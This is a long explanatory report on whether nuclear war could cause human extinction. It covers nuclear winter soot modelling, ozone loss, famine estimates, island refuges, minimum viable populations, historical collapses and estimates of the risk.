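Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the effect on climate depends heavily on how much fuel burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), they modelled plumes from fires that burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, and rain removed the soot before it could affect the global climate. When they modelled a hundred simultaneous fires that burned 16 grams per square centimetre and resembled historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. It blocked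 sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. The Livermore result fits this pattern poorly, and where scientists work doesn't show how much fuel a city such as Karachi contains. Robock, Xia and Mian still argue, in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026), that even a limited war could disrupt the climate and global food supplies.

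### What carries over to a larger war

Some features of a war between the United States and Russia would make a severe nuclear winter more likely than the Los Alamos results suggest. The area that a warhead's heat can ignite grows faster with yield than the area its blast flattens, so with larger warheads, more of the fire would burn in standing buildings. This weakens the argument about rubble. There would also be many more fires. Jon Reisner, who led the Los Alamos work, estimated in 2019 that significantly affecting the climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. A full-scale war could easily exceed that.

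The Atlanta suburb was a poor stand-in for Karachi, but it is a reasonable one for some of the targets in a Russian attack. By Toon, Robock and Turco's formula, a city in a rich country needs about 2,900 people per square km to have enough fuel for a firestorm, and many American suburbs are less dense than that. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago also did not produce a firestorm.

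Even if the critics are right that the 150 Tg figure is too high, a full-scale war would still affect the climate unless the error is very large. If only a tenth of that soot reached the upper atmosphere, the amount would still be 15 Tg, three times what Mills and colleagues used.

### The National Academies study

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling: a large war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It advised modellers to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets.

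Some earlier researchers had assumed that states would fire all their warheads. The committee thought they were more likely to use about half, keeping the rest to deter or fight other countries. It took this assumption from studies published in 1975 and 1985. The effect on the soot estimate could be large. Toon and colleagues estimated 180 Tg from 4,400 warheads, and in proportion 2,000 would produce about 80 Tg. The real figure could be higher if attackers hit the densest cities first, or lower if they aimed mainly at missile silos and remote bases.

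The committee judged the climate physics relatively sound and the knowledge of fires much weaker. Researchers have poor data on how much burnable material cities contain and a poor understanding of how rubble burns and how much soot each fuel emits. They can't reliably predict how high the plumes would rise or how much soot rain would remove on the way up. The committee stressed that uncertainty accumulates with each step. It is greatest at the last step, where the outcome depends on how people behave.

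The review can't settle the dispute between the Los Alamos group and the group at Rutgers University, where Robock and Coupe worked. The committee did no quantitative modelling of its own and did not connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. Ross observes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. Its main proposal was for model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run the same inputs through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

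### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot heats the stratosphere by tens of degrees, which speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light can reach the ground, unless the soot blocks it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used existing simulations to work out which effect is larger.

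After a regional war that produces 5 Tg of soot, more UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn, reaches the ground because ozone loss outweighs the smoke's blocking of sunlight. In one simulation, the world lost about 25% of its ozone and UV-B rose by about 20%. A newer simulation used the same amount of soot but added chlorine and bromine from burning city materials. Ozone loss rose to about 40% and the increase in UV-B to as much as 55%, so the chemistry of the smoke matters a great deal.

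After a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the soot at first blocks more ultraviolet light than the loss of ozone lets through, and UV-B at the ground falls by about 90% within six months. The soot then clears while the ozone is still depleted, by up to 75%, and after eight or nine years UV-B is about 40% above normal. In the tropics, the ultraviolet index, a standard measure of sunburn risk, passes 35. The World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme.

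Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the century after the regional war, about as many as skin cancer caused worldwide in 2000. For the larger war they estimate about 16,000 fewer deaths than normal, because of the years of darkness. These totals assume the population of 2000, no deaths from the war or from hunger, and no change in how long people spend outdoors, so they are not forecasts. Even so, skin cancer deaths on this scale have almost no bearing on extinction. Damage to crops, animals and plankton could matter much more, but Xu and colleagues do not estimate it. In the larger war, the extra ultraviolet light would arrive just as farming was becoming possible again.

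### Comparing nuclear winter with a mass extinction

Starr's comparison with the death of the dinosaurs depends on how much soot the asteroid produced, and estimates vary widely. Coupe and colleagues cite tens of thousands of teragrams (Tg), more than a hundred times their nuclear case. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* considers only 500 to 2,600 Tg, about three to seventeen times the nuclear case. In its model, 500 Tg cut sunlight by 50 to 60% and 1,500 Tg cut it by 80 to 85%. Coupe and colleagues found a loss of 60 to 70% in the first six months after a nuclear war. If the lower estimates of the asteroid's soot are right, a worst-case nuclear winter would be closer to that disaster than the higher estimates suggest. Even so, many animals survived the asteroid without being able to store food or make fire, as humans can.

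Much larger arsenals would make more soot, though the supply of fuel sets a limit. At 5.5 to 11 tonnes per person, the world's 8.2 billion people live among roughly 45,000 to 90,000 Tg of burnable material. With the central values in the earlier table, burning every town and village would put about 600 to 1,200 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. This is a rough upper limit, because villages rarely hold enough fuel for a firestorm, but it falls within the lower range of estimates for the asteroid. The reassuring results of climate models for present arsenals therefore don't extend to the enormous ones that Shulman described.

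In the 150 Tg simulations for present arsenals, parts of the world stay above freezing, sunlight falls to about a third of normal in the worst months, and most of the cooling is in the northern hemisphere. Cold alone therefore seems unlikely to kill everyone. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, and Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 simulations, thought extinction very unlikely even with 150 Tg of soot. But these climate models don't include farms, grain stores or governments. Food modellers who added crops and diets to the 150 Tg case estimated that more than five billion people could die, mostly of hunger.

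## Food and survival models after a nuclear winter

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led the work behind the estimate of five billion deaths. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported the estimate in August 2022. Her team fed the results of a climate model into a crop model, which simulates maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat harvests, and a fishery model, which simulates the wild catch at sea. The team assumed that harvests of other crops would fall by the average for those four, then calculated how many calories each country would have per person.

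### Six wars

Five of the six simulated wars are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. The last column shows how many of the 6.7 billion people alive in 2010 would have no food at the end of the second year.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
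| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The team's much-quoted figure of more than two billion deaths after an India-Pakistan war comes from the cases with 37 and 47 Tg of soot. In the 47 Tg case, the two countries use 500 weapons, but they have only about 360 between them. In the 37 Tg case, they use about 70% of their actual combined arsenal, all on cities.

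In the 5 Tg case, the harvest of the four crops falls by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be a bigger shortfall than any since records began in 1961. The harvest falls by up to 50% in the 47 Tg case and by about 90% in the third and fourth years of the 150 Tg case.

The death toll also depends on what people do. Xia's team assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. They tried several ways of dealing with livestock. In the version shown in the table, people eat half the grain now fed to animals, and the animals get the rest.

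In the smallest war, the halt in trade matters more than the cold. Even with no loss of harvest, stopping trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food from their own country. If countries shared food evenly, the harvest after 5 Tg of soot would feed everyone. The harvest after 47 Tg would still be enough if people also wasted no food at home and ate all the crops now grown for animals. After 150 Tg, the harvest would be too small to feed everyone, however it was shared.

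Countries that export food do well after the smaller wars because they can keep the food they would have sold. After the 5 Tg war, the calories available to Americans rise by 71%, since they stop exporting crops and eat half of their animal feed. After the 150 Tg war, the largest, they fall by 99%. In France, available calories rise by 59% after the 5 Tg war and fall by 99% after the 150 Tg war. India, which is closer to the equator, loses 1% in the first case and 65% in the second. After the 150 Tg war, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive.

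Australia fares best. Without trade it would get almost half of its calories from wheat, and in the model Australian wheat grows about as well in the cooler climate as it does now, or better. This result depends heavily on wheat and on a single crop model, and Xia's team ran each case above 5 Tg only once. The crop model leaves out killing frosts and ultraviolet damage, and its designers built it for the present climate or a warmer one. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that national totals also don't show how much farming varies within a country.

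### Why billions of deaths still leave survivors

If everyone shared the food left after the 150 Tg war equally, each person would get about 650 kilocalories (kcal) a day. A resting body burns more than that, so everyone would starve. In Xia's model, about 1.36 billion people survive because some countries keep far more food than others, and because the model assumes that each country gives full rations to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Subtracting all 360 million people killed by the bombs from the number of survivors leaves about 1 billion.

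A few countries would have more food than they need. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, by the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson, applied an early version of Xia's crop results to 38 island countries. Of these, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would still produce at least 2,200 kcal per person per day after 150 Tg of soot, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. Australia would produce 9,483, enough for its own population and 85 million others.

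New Zealand shows how the calculation works:

| New Zealand's food | kcal per person per day |
|---|---|
| Produced in an ordinary year, including exports | 9,569 |
| Produced after 150 Tg of soot (a 58% loss) | 4,000 |
| Needed | 2,200 |
| Surplus | 1,800 |

New Zealand's food surplus in a nuclear winter would feed about 4.2 million people in addition to the 5.1 million who live there. Later crop results put the loss of food production at 61%, which would leave about 3,700 kcal per person per day. On either estimate, the country could lose more than half its food production and still feed everyone who lives there, because it now exports most of what it produces.

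But much of that food is milk, and dairying needs trucks to collect the milk every day and large factories to process it. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, asked whether New Zealanders could live on crops that survive frost. Current production of these crops would supply only 29% of the country's food energy needs in the 150 Tg case. Wheat and a small area of carrots could supply all of the energy and protein on 48% of existing cropland, but farmers would have to plant far more wheat than they do today, and New Zealand imports some of its seed. Livestock might help in the meantime, since the main pasture grasses tolerate frost.

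### Adaptation and emergency foods

In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues estimated how many more people the world could feed if governments and farmers responded quickly. Most of them work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that researches and promotes emergency foods. They took Xia's 150 Tg harvests and calculated the best use of each country's available food, month by month for ten years. The percentages below are the share of people who could get 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

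| Response | Food trade stops | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15% | – |
| Less waste; animal feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people's needs ahead of animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Also emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

Without trade, the increase from 15% to 51% would feed nearly three billion more people and requires no new technology. Part of the gain comes from saving stored grain and meat for the coldest years. These stores include the reserve that countries normally carry over in case the next harvest is poor.

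Producing the emergency foods would take an enormous industrial effort. Rivers and colleagues expect that moving cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes, sugar beet and wheat into the tropics would raise the harvest in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal. Builders would also put up 190 million hectares of simple plastic greenhouses, an area about the size of Mexico. Paper mills would make sugar from wood, and new factories would grow edible bacteria on natural gas.

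Seaweed grows fast in cold, dim water, but people can't safely get much more than a tenth of their calories from it because of its iodine. Farmers would have to add 2,100 square km of seaweed farms a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. The world produced 224 tonnes a day in 2016.

These foods would also arrive too late for some countries. In the model without trade, Nigeria runs short within six months because it stores little food and harvests late in the year. Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case, and think the emergency foods would work only if $30 million to $300 million were spent on research and trial plants beforehand.

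In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), largely written in 2023, Adin Richards considered a harsher case in which every crop dies at once and nobody can grow more. Richards asked whether the United States could replace farming before its food stores ran out. Starting in September, just before the main harvest, the stores would last 21 to 22 months if Americans cut waste, ate an average of 2,100 kcal a day and stopped feeding grain to animals. Starting in December, they would last almost 70 months. More fishing and sugar made from wood could stretch the September stores to about 26 months.

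Feeding the United States with crops grown indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates. Bacteria fed on natural gas look much more practical. Companies already produce them as animal feed, and feeding the country with them would take about 16% of its annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion in new factories. Richards thinks the country could probably build the factories in time, but with little room for error if the disaster came in September.

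The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looked at diets that combine several emergency foods and found no life-threatening deficiencies, provided that enough of each food was available.

This study matters to the extinction question because it assumes no farming at all. If a country with working factories could survive the loss of every crop, starvation could wipe out humanity only if industry failed too. However, the United States would be one of the main targets in a large nuclear war. Countries outside the war would be more likely to have intact factories, but most of them store less food per person, and Richards analyses few of them in as much detail.

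### What the food models take for granted

The studies differ in what they assume about trade, but all of them assume a good deal of working industry and public order:

| Study | Industry | International food trade | Public order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia's team | Farmers still have fuel and fertiliser | Stops | People without rations don't take food from those who have them |
| Rivers and colleagues | Factories, power and banks work | Both cases tested | Governments can ration food and redirect crops |
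| Richards | Undamaged | Stops | The whole country accepts rationing |
| Boyd and Wilson (food figures) | Farmers still have fuel | Stops | People share food fairly |

Fuel is New Zealand's clearest weakness. The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel. Farmers need diesel to harvest crops, and trucks carry almost all of the country's food. Boyd and Wilson also list fertiliser, tyres, lubricating oil, electronics and spare parts among the imports that would run out. They don't accept that New Zealand's technology and institutions would survive largely intact. In their worst case, one failure leads to another until the country is farming at roughly the level of the 18th century.

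If shortages of fuel, fertiliser and parts cut New Zealand's remaining 4,000 kcal per person by another 45%, production would fall to 2,200 kcal, just enough to feed everyone. A cut of 70%, near the top of estimates for losing farm inputs, would leave 1,200 kcal, enough for about 55% of the population. The famine would be terrible, but more than two and a half million people would survive. Australia could still feed its own people if its production fell by up to another 77%. These calculations assume that food can be moved to wherever it is needed, but a breakdown in transport could starve the cities even while farms had a surplus.

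Trade would probably collapse. Several countries banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a nuclear winter would be a far larger shock than any of these. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, modelled the trade network after a severe loss of sunlight and found that many countries would lose between 50% and 100% of their food imports. The 109% in the table above is therefore better evidence of what the world could produce than of what people would eat.

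Northern countries would also have trouble supplying water and energy. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, reports that deep frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude, an area that includes all of Europe and nearly all of the United States. Solar and wind power would fall just as imported fuel became scarce.

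Public order matters most in the countries with too little food. If a country with enough food for a quarter of its people shares it equally, almost everyone dies. It can keep a quarter of them alive only by sharing the food unequally. Xia's model assumes that a government could impose this without a fight. But people would riot, hoard, steal and flee, and the fighting could destroy crops and stores that might have kept some of them alive. The number of survivors in the worst-hit countries could therefore be well below the model's figure.

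Other assumptions make the same model too pessimistic. It assumes that farmers facing a second failed summer would plant the same varieties in the same fields, and that hungry people would still give livestock half of the feed grain. Xia's team left out new crop varieties, greenhouses and emergency foods because they doubted that people could make all those changes by the second year. That doubt is reasonable for seaweed farms and gas-fed bacteria, but much less convincing for slaughtering livestock and eating the feed, which farmers in New England did to some extent in 1816, when a volcanic eruption ruined their summer. The 150 Tg of soot is also close to a worst case, and a war that produced a third as much would leave about half the normal harvest.

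The estimate of five billion deaths could thus be wrong by billions in either direction. An error of that size would not imply extinction unless the model were also badly wrong about the places where food is most plentiful.

### What would have to fail for nobody to survive

Keeping a small group alive would take very little food. Based on the figures Wilson and colleagues use for wheat, 10,000 people eating 2,100 kcal a day would need about 23,000 tonnes for ten years. That would fit in a small bulk carrier and is roughly a thousandth of Australia's wheat harvest in an ordinary year. People can't stay healthy on wheat alone, but most would also have some fish, meat or vegetables.

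Extinction by famine would therefore require harvests, fishing and stores to fail almost completely in every refuge. Jehn and colleagues rate Australia the most resilient country to a loss of sunlight, followed by Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. They ranked countries partly by how often other researchers credit each with some advantage, so the order is only a rough guide. The four countries have different governments, crops and sources of energy, and the Pacific separates Australia and New Zealand from Argentina and Brazil, so a war in South America wouldn't destroy the harvest in Australia.

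Some of the refuges don't depend much on industry. In Boyd and Wilson's figures, food production after 150 Tg of soot falls by 13% in Solomon Islands and by 4% in Vanuatu, which together have about a million people. Jehn and colleagues think traditional ways of life could continue there after a global catastrophe. These islands lack the manufacturing to sustain a modern economy, which is a much greater problem for the survival of civilisation than for the survival of the species. Boyd and Wilson expected "pockets of survivors" around the world even in the most severe case, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023).

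An attacker could directly strike some refuges, such as Australia, which hosts the intelligence base at Pine Gap, and Iceland, which belongs to NATO. But an attacker that wanted to kill everyone would also have to destroy many places like Vanuatu and Uruguay.

Refugees or invaders might also overwhelm a country that still had food. They would need ships and fuel to reach New Zealand in large numbers, and if they seized its food, they would survive in place of some of the people already there. Fighting over food could cause extinction only if it destroyed nearly all the food in every refuge, so that even the winners starved.

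A single cause that reached every refuge would be more dangerous than a series of local failures. The southern hemisphere and the tropics might cool more than the climate model predicts, or ultraviolet light might ruin the crops that survived the cold. The crop model might also be wrong about how plants grow in the dim light of a nuclear winter, since nobody has yet calibrated a crop model for those conditions. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were running the first growth-chamber trials in early 2026.

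More soot could have the same effect. The surpluses estimated for Australia and New Zealand are for a war fought with today's weapons. Far larger arsenals might produce 600 to 1,200 Tg of soot, and there are no comparable harvest estimates for those amounts.

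## Historical evidence on collapse and recovery

In the food models, some people survive every war, including about a billion after the largest. But the models cover only the first few years, and people who lived through the famine could still die out later, or survive without ever rebuilding. No disaster in recorded history has killed most of the world's people, so researchers have to reason from smaller or much older ones.

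### How many survivors would be too few

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, considered three levels of mass death and asked whether the survivors of each would die out within about a generation.

| Killed at the start | Left alive | Other damage | Her guess at later numbers | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions, if civilisation collapses | Exceedingly unlikely |
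| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the 90% case, only 800 million people are alive when the famine begins, so it is already harsher than the worst war in Xia's food model.

Rodriguez relies heavily on a "grace period" in which survivors live on leftover goods while they learn to farm, fish and hunt. If billions survived, the stores would feed them for a year at most, and she expects people to fight until the supplies could support those left. With 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years. Most would spoil long before that, but she expects the supplies to last more than a decade. Many survivors would already know how to grow food, since one to two billion people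 are subsistence farmers.

Some people have failed to learn survival skills in time. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries. Rodriguez responds that survivors of a collapse would have books, and she found most of the techniques such explorers lacked in a popular survival handbook. A commenter on her post warned that starving people might wipe out the animals and plants that later hunters and gatherers would need.

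Her main argument for the 99.99% case is that the survivors would be scattered. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. At 99% per group, it rises to 45%. The result also depends heavily on the number of groups. With eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all is 17%, even though each group is more likely to survive.

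This arithmetic assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which Rodriguez acknowledges is not quite true. If there were a 5% chance that something, such as an engineered disease that persisted in animals, would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

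### The minimum viable population

A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to persist for a stated period. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations that give a minimum of 98. Today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Other estimates of the minimum viable population are much higher. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a median of 5,816 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*. In their simulations, a population of 1,000 always died out if the share of women giving birth each year fell from 33% to 25%. Such a fall could happen in sparse populations, where people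 have trouble finding partners.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Vaesen and colleagues ran their simulations for 10,000 years. A group of 1,000 could easily last a century and still eventually die out if it never grew. Groups that survived a nuclear war would need to grow or find each other, and distance alone probably wouldn't stop them from meeting. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have about 1,900 square km, a square 43 km across. Oceans would separate many of them, and fear of disease or violence might keep others apart.

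### The Americas after 1492

European colonisation of the Americas is the closest precedent for population losses above 90%. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that colonisation wiped out about 75% of known indigenous societies in Brazil and over 95% of their people. Disease, slavery and violence also destroyed the urban farming societies along the coasts and major rivers.

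Hamilton and colleagues used censuses of the 238 contacted societies that remain. The median low point after contact was 108 people, and a few groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. About 85% of the societies then grew, many of them by 3 to 4% a year, although some of the recorded growth came from groups merging. A group of 1,000 would reach a million in about 176 years at 4% annual growth, but would take nearly 900 years at 0.8%, the rate in Vaesen and colleagues' basic model.

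The censuses cover only societies that survived, so 108 is a typical low point for survivors, not a safe minimum. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations, which ignore inbreeding, the chance of dying out within a century was 98% for two people and about zero for more than 500.

The survivors in Brazil already knew how to live off the forest, and the climate stayed much the same. Most survivors of a nuclear war would have neither advantage. But they would not face centuries of colonists bringing new diseases and taking their land.

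### The Black Death

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) estimates that the Black Death of 1347 to 1353 killed between 5% and 14% of the world's population. The same share today would be 400 million to 1.1 billion people. Historians often say that the plague killed half of Europe, but their best records come from a few regions. In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) used pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands to trace where farming shrank. They found devastation in some regions and little or no effect in others.

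England was among the places worst hit by the Black Death. Its population fell from about 5 million to about 2.5 million and took two to three centuries to recover. Yet *More continuity than change following the Black Death epidemic in medieval Cambridge* (Robb, Dittmar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country lost no technologies or bodies of knowledge, and that its political order largely held.

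The Black Death is good evidence that a society can lose half its people and keep working. But the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, so each survivor had more land and wages rose. A nuclear war would destroy cities and cut harvests, leaving less for each survivor. Medieval Europe was also at least three-quarters rural, and a village that lost half its people could still grow its own food. A modern farm needs fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere.

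### Tambora and Toba

Large volcanic eruptions are a closer comparison to nuclear winter because they also put a haze into the stratosphere. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in April 1815 and cooled the world's land by about 1.9°C in 1816, contributing to famines in Europe, India and China. In *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023) found that 31 large islands cooled less than places at the same latitude deep inside continents. The mildest effects were in the southern hemisphere. This supports the idea of island refuges, though food production still suffered on eight of the 12 islands with records.

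The Tambora eruption is at best a fair guide to a small nuclear winter. Farmers in 1816 had to get through only one ruined summer, and the cooling was a fraction of that in simulations with 150 Tg of soot.

The eruption of Toba, also in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest humans have lived through. Some researchers have argued since the 1990s that it cooled the world by 3 to 5°C and nearly wiped out our species. Recent evidence from Africa, where most humans then lived, suggests a much smaller effect. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (2026), Park, Lane and colleagues examined mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, which settles in a visible layer each year. Just above the Toba ash they found signs of drought and cooling that lasted less than two years. They put the cooling at about 0.5°C and certainly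 under 1°C, and think it unlikely that the eruption seriously affected people in Africa.

The evidence is less clear nearer the volcano. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) found that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption. But according to *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, present-day Indians' ancestors separated from those of sub-Saharan Africans only about 54,000 years ago, so the earlier inhabitants may have left few descendants. Evidence from one lake can't establish what happened worldwide, but the theory that the eruption nearly drove humans extinct now looks weak.

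A long global winter after the Toba eruption would have been an alarming precedent, but also a reassuring one, because people with stone tools would have survived something like a nuclear winter. If East Africa hardly cooled, their survival there is little evidence of how humans would cope with one.

### Rebuilding industry

In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked how long recovery would take if survivors lost both industry and farming, a deliberately pessimistic starting point. Recovery would start from a much higher level if Australia or Argentina kept its farms, workshops and government, as the food models suggest is possible.

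Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects people to regain it quickly in a stable climate. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened only once, in 18th-century Britain, and then spread. Some historians think that Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez guesses that the step from farming to industry would take 10,000 years on average if history ran again, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much the remains of our civilisation would change the pace:

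| Factor | Speed relative to the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the last row gives Rodriguez's best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000. Most of the reduction comes from institutions and values, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. By the time she published it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for millennia.

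Fuel is the most serious material obstacle. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, argues in an essay reposted by Subrealism (2016) that the hard part would be producing the heat to make materials such as steel, bricks and cement. A hectare of managed woodland yields as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Replacing it would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, between a fifth and nearly half of Great Britain, and the woodland would have competed with crops for land.

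Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal is still near the surface. One open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It used enormous modern machines, though, and people with shovels would get far less. Survivors elsewhere would also have to find their own deposits or trade for the coal.

Wood and water could replace some fossil fuels. According to *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, Dartnell points to Brazil, where industry uses charcoal from fast-growing trees. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he also imagines a society running electric trains and trams on wind and water power. But Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* suggests that high technology may not outlast the fuels that made it possible. The only inventions it treats as certainly independent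 of fossil fuels are those from before 1712, when the first commercial steam engine began pumping water out of coal mines.

Metal should be less of a problem than fuel. Miners have used up many of the easiest ores, but much of that metal, already refined, is now in buildings, vehicles and machines. Some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years. Survivors would still need heat to melt and reshape them.

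Knowledge would probably survive on paper. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, and some 80,000 in countries with very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Using the knowledge would be harder. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete and did not regain it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small groups also lose skills over time because few pupils surpass their teachers. Alexander Rose, director of the Long Now Foundation, says in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

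### Whether survival is too low a bar

Critics of Ladish's article objected that he had answered too narrow a question. They argued that survivors might never regain modern technology, which would be an existential catastrophe and would leave them unable to deflect an asteroid. Even if they did, the war might have worsened their politics, their values and the way they went on to develop AI. The critic who made this case most fully thought permanent loss of technology fairly unlikely, but was much less sure of that than of humanity's survival. Ladish replied that he had meant only direct extinction, and that he expected survivors to recover lost technology relatively quickly.

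A slow recovery would expose people to more disasters while they were weak. Wilson and colleagues cite a rate of 1.6 eruptions per thousand years at least as large as Tambora's. If recovery took a thousand years, the chance of at least one such eruption would be about 80%. Tambora didn't threaten the species, but a similar eruption could ruin a small farming society that had no one to trade with.

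History offers little evidence on the objection about politics and values. Most European institutions survived the Black Death, while colonisation destroyed those of most societies in Brazil. In both cases, other parts of the world kept functioning, so neither shows what people would build after a global collapse.

The record of human survival is also subject to a selection effect. If an earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it, so people who look back will always find that their species survived, whether the danger was small or they were lucky. The effect is weaker for local disasters, because outsiders live to record them. Those records include many extinctions, such as those of the Neanderthals and most of Brazil's indigenous societies.

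Researchers have nevertheless used our long survival to estimate an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. Rodriguez quotes an estimate that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. The selection effect weakens this argument, which doesn't apply to nuclear war because people have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years.

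## Estimates of the probability of nuclear war and extinction

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases, so analysts break it into steps:

P(extinction) = P(war) × P(severe nuclear winter, given war) × P(no survivors, given such a winter)

This leaves out extinction by blast or fallout alone, and all of the indirect risk.

### A worked example

If the probability of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year, the chance of at least one in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^74, or about 25%. The annual figure is Rodriguez's average of several published estimates for a war between the two countries, as reported in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 project, put the probability of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%.

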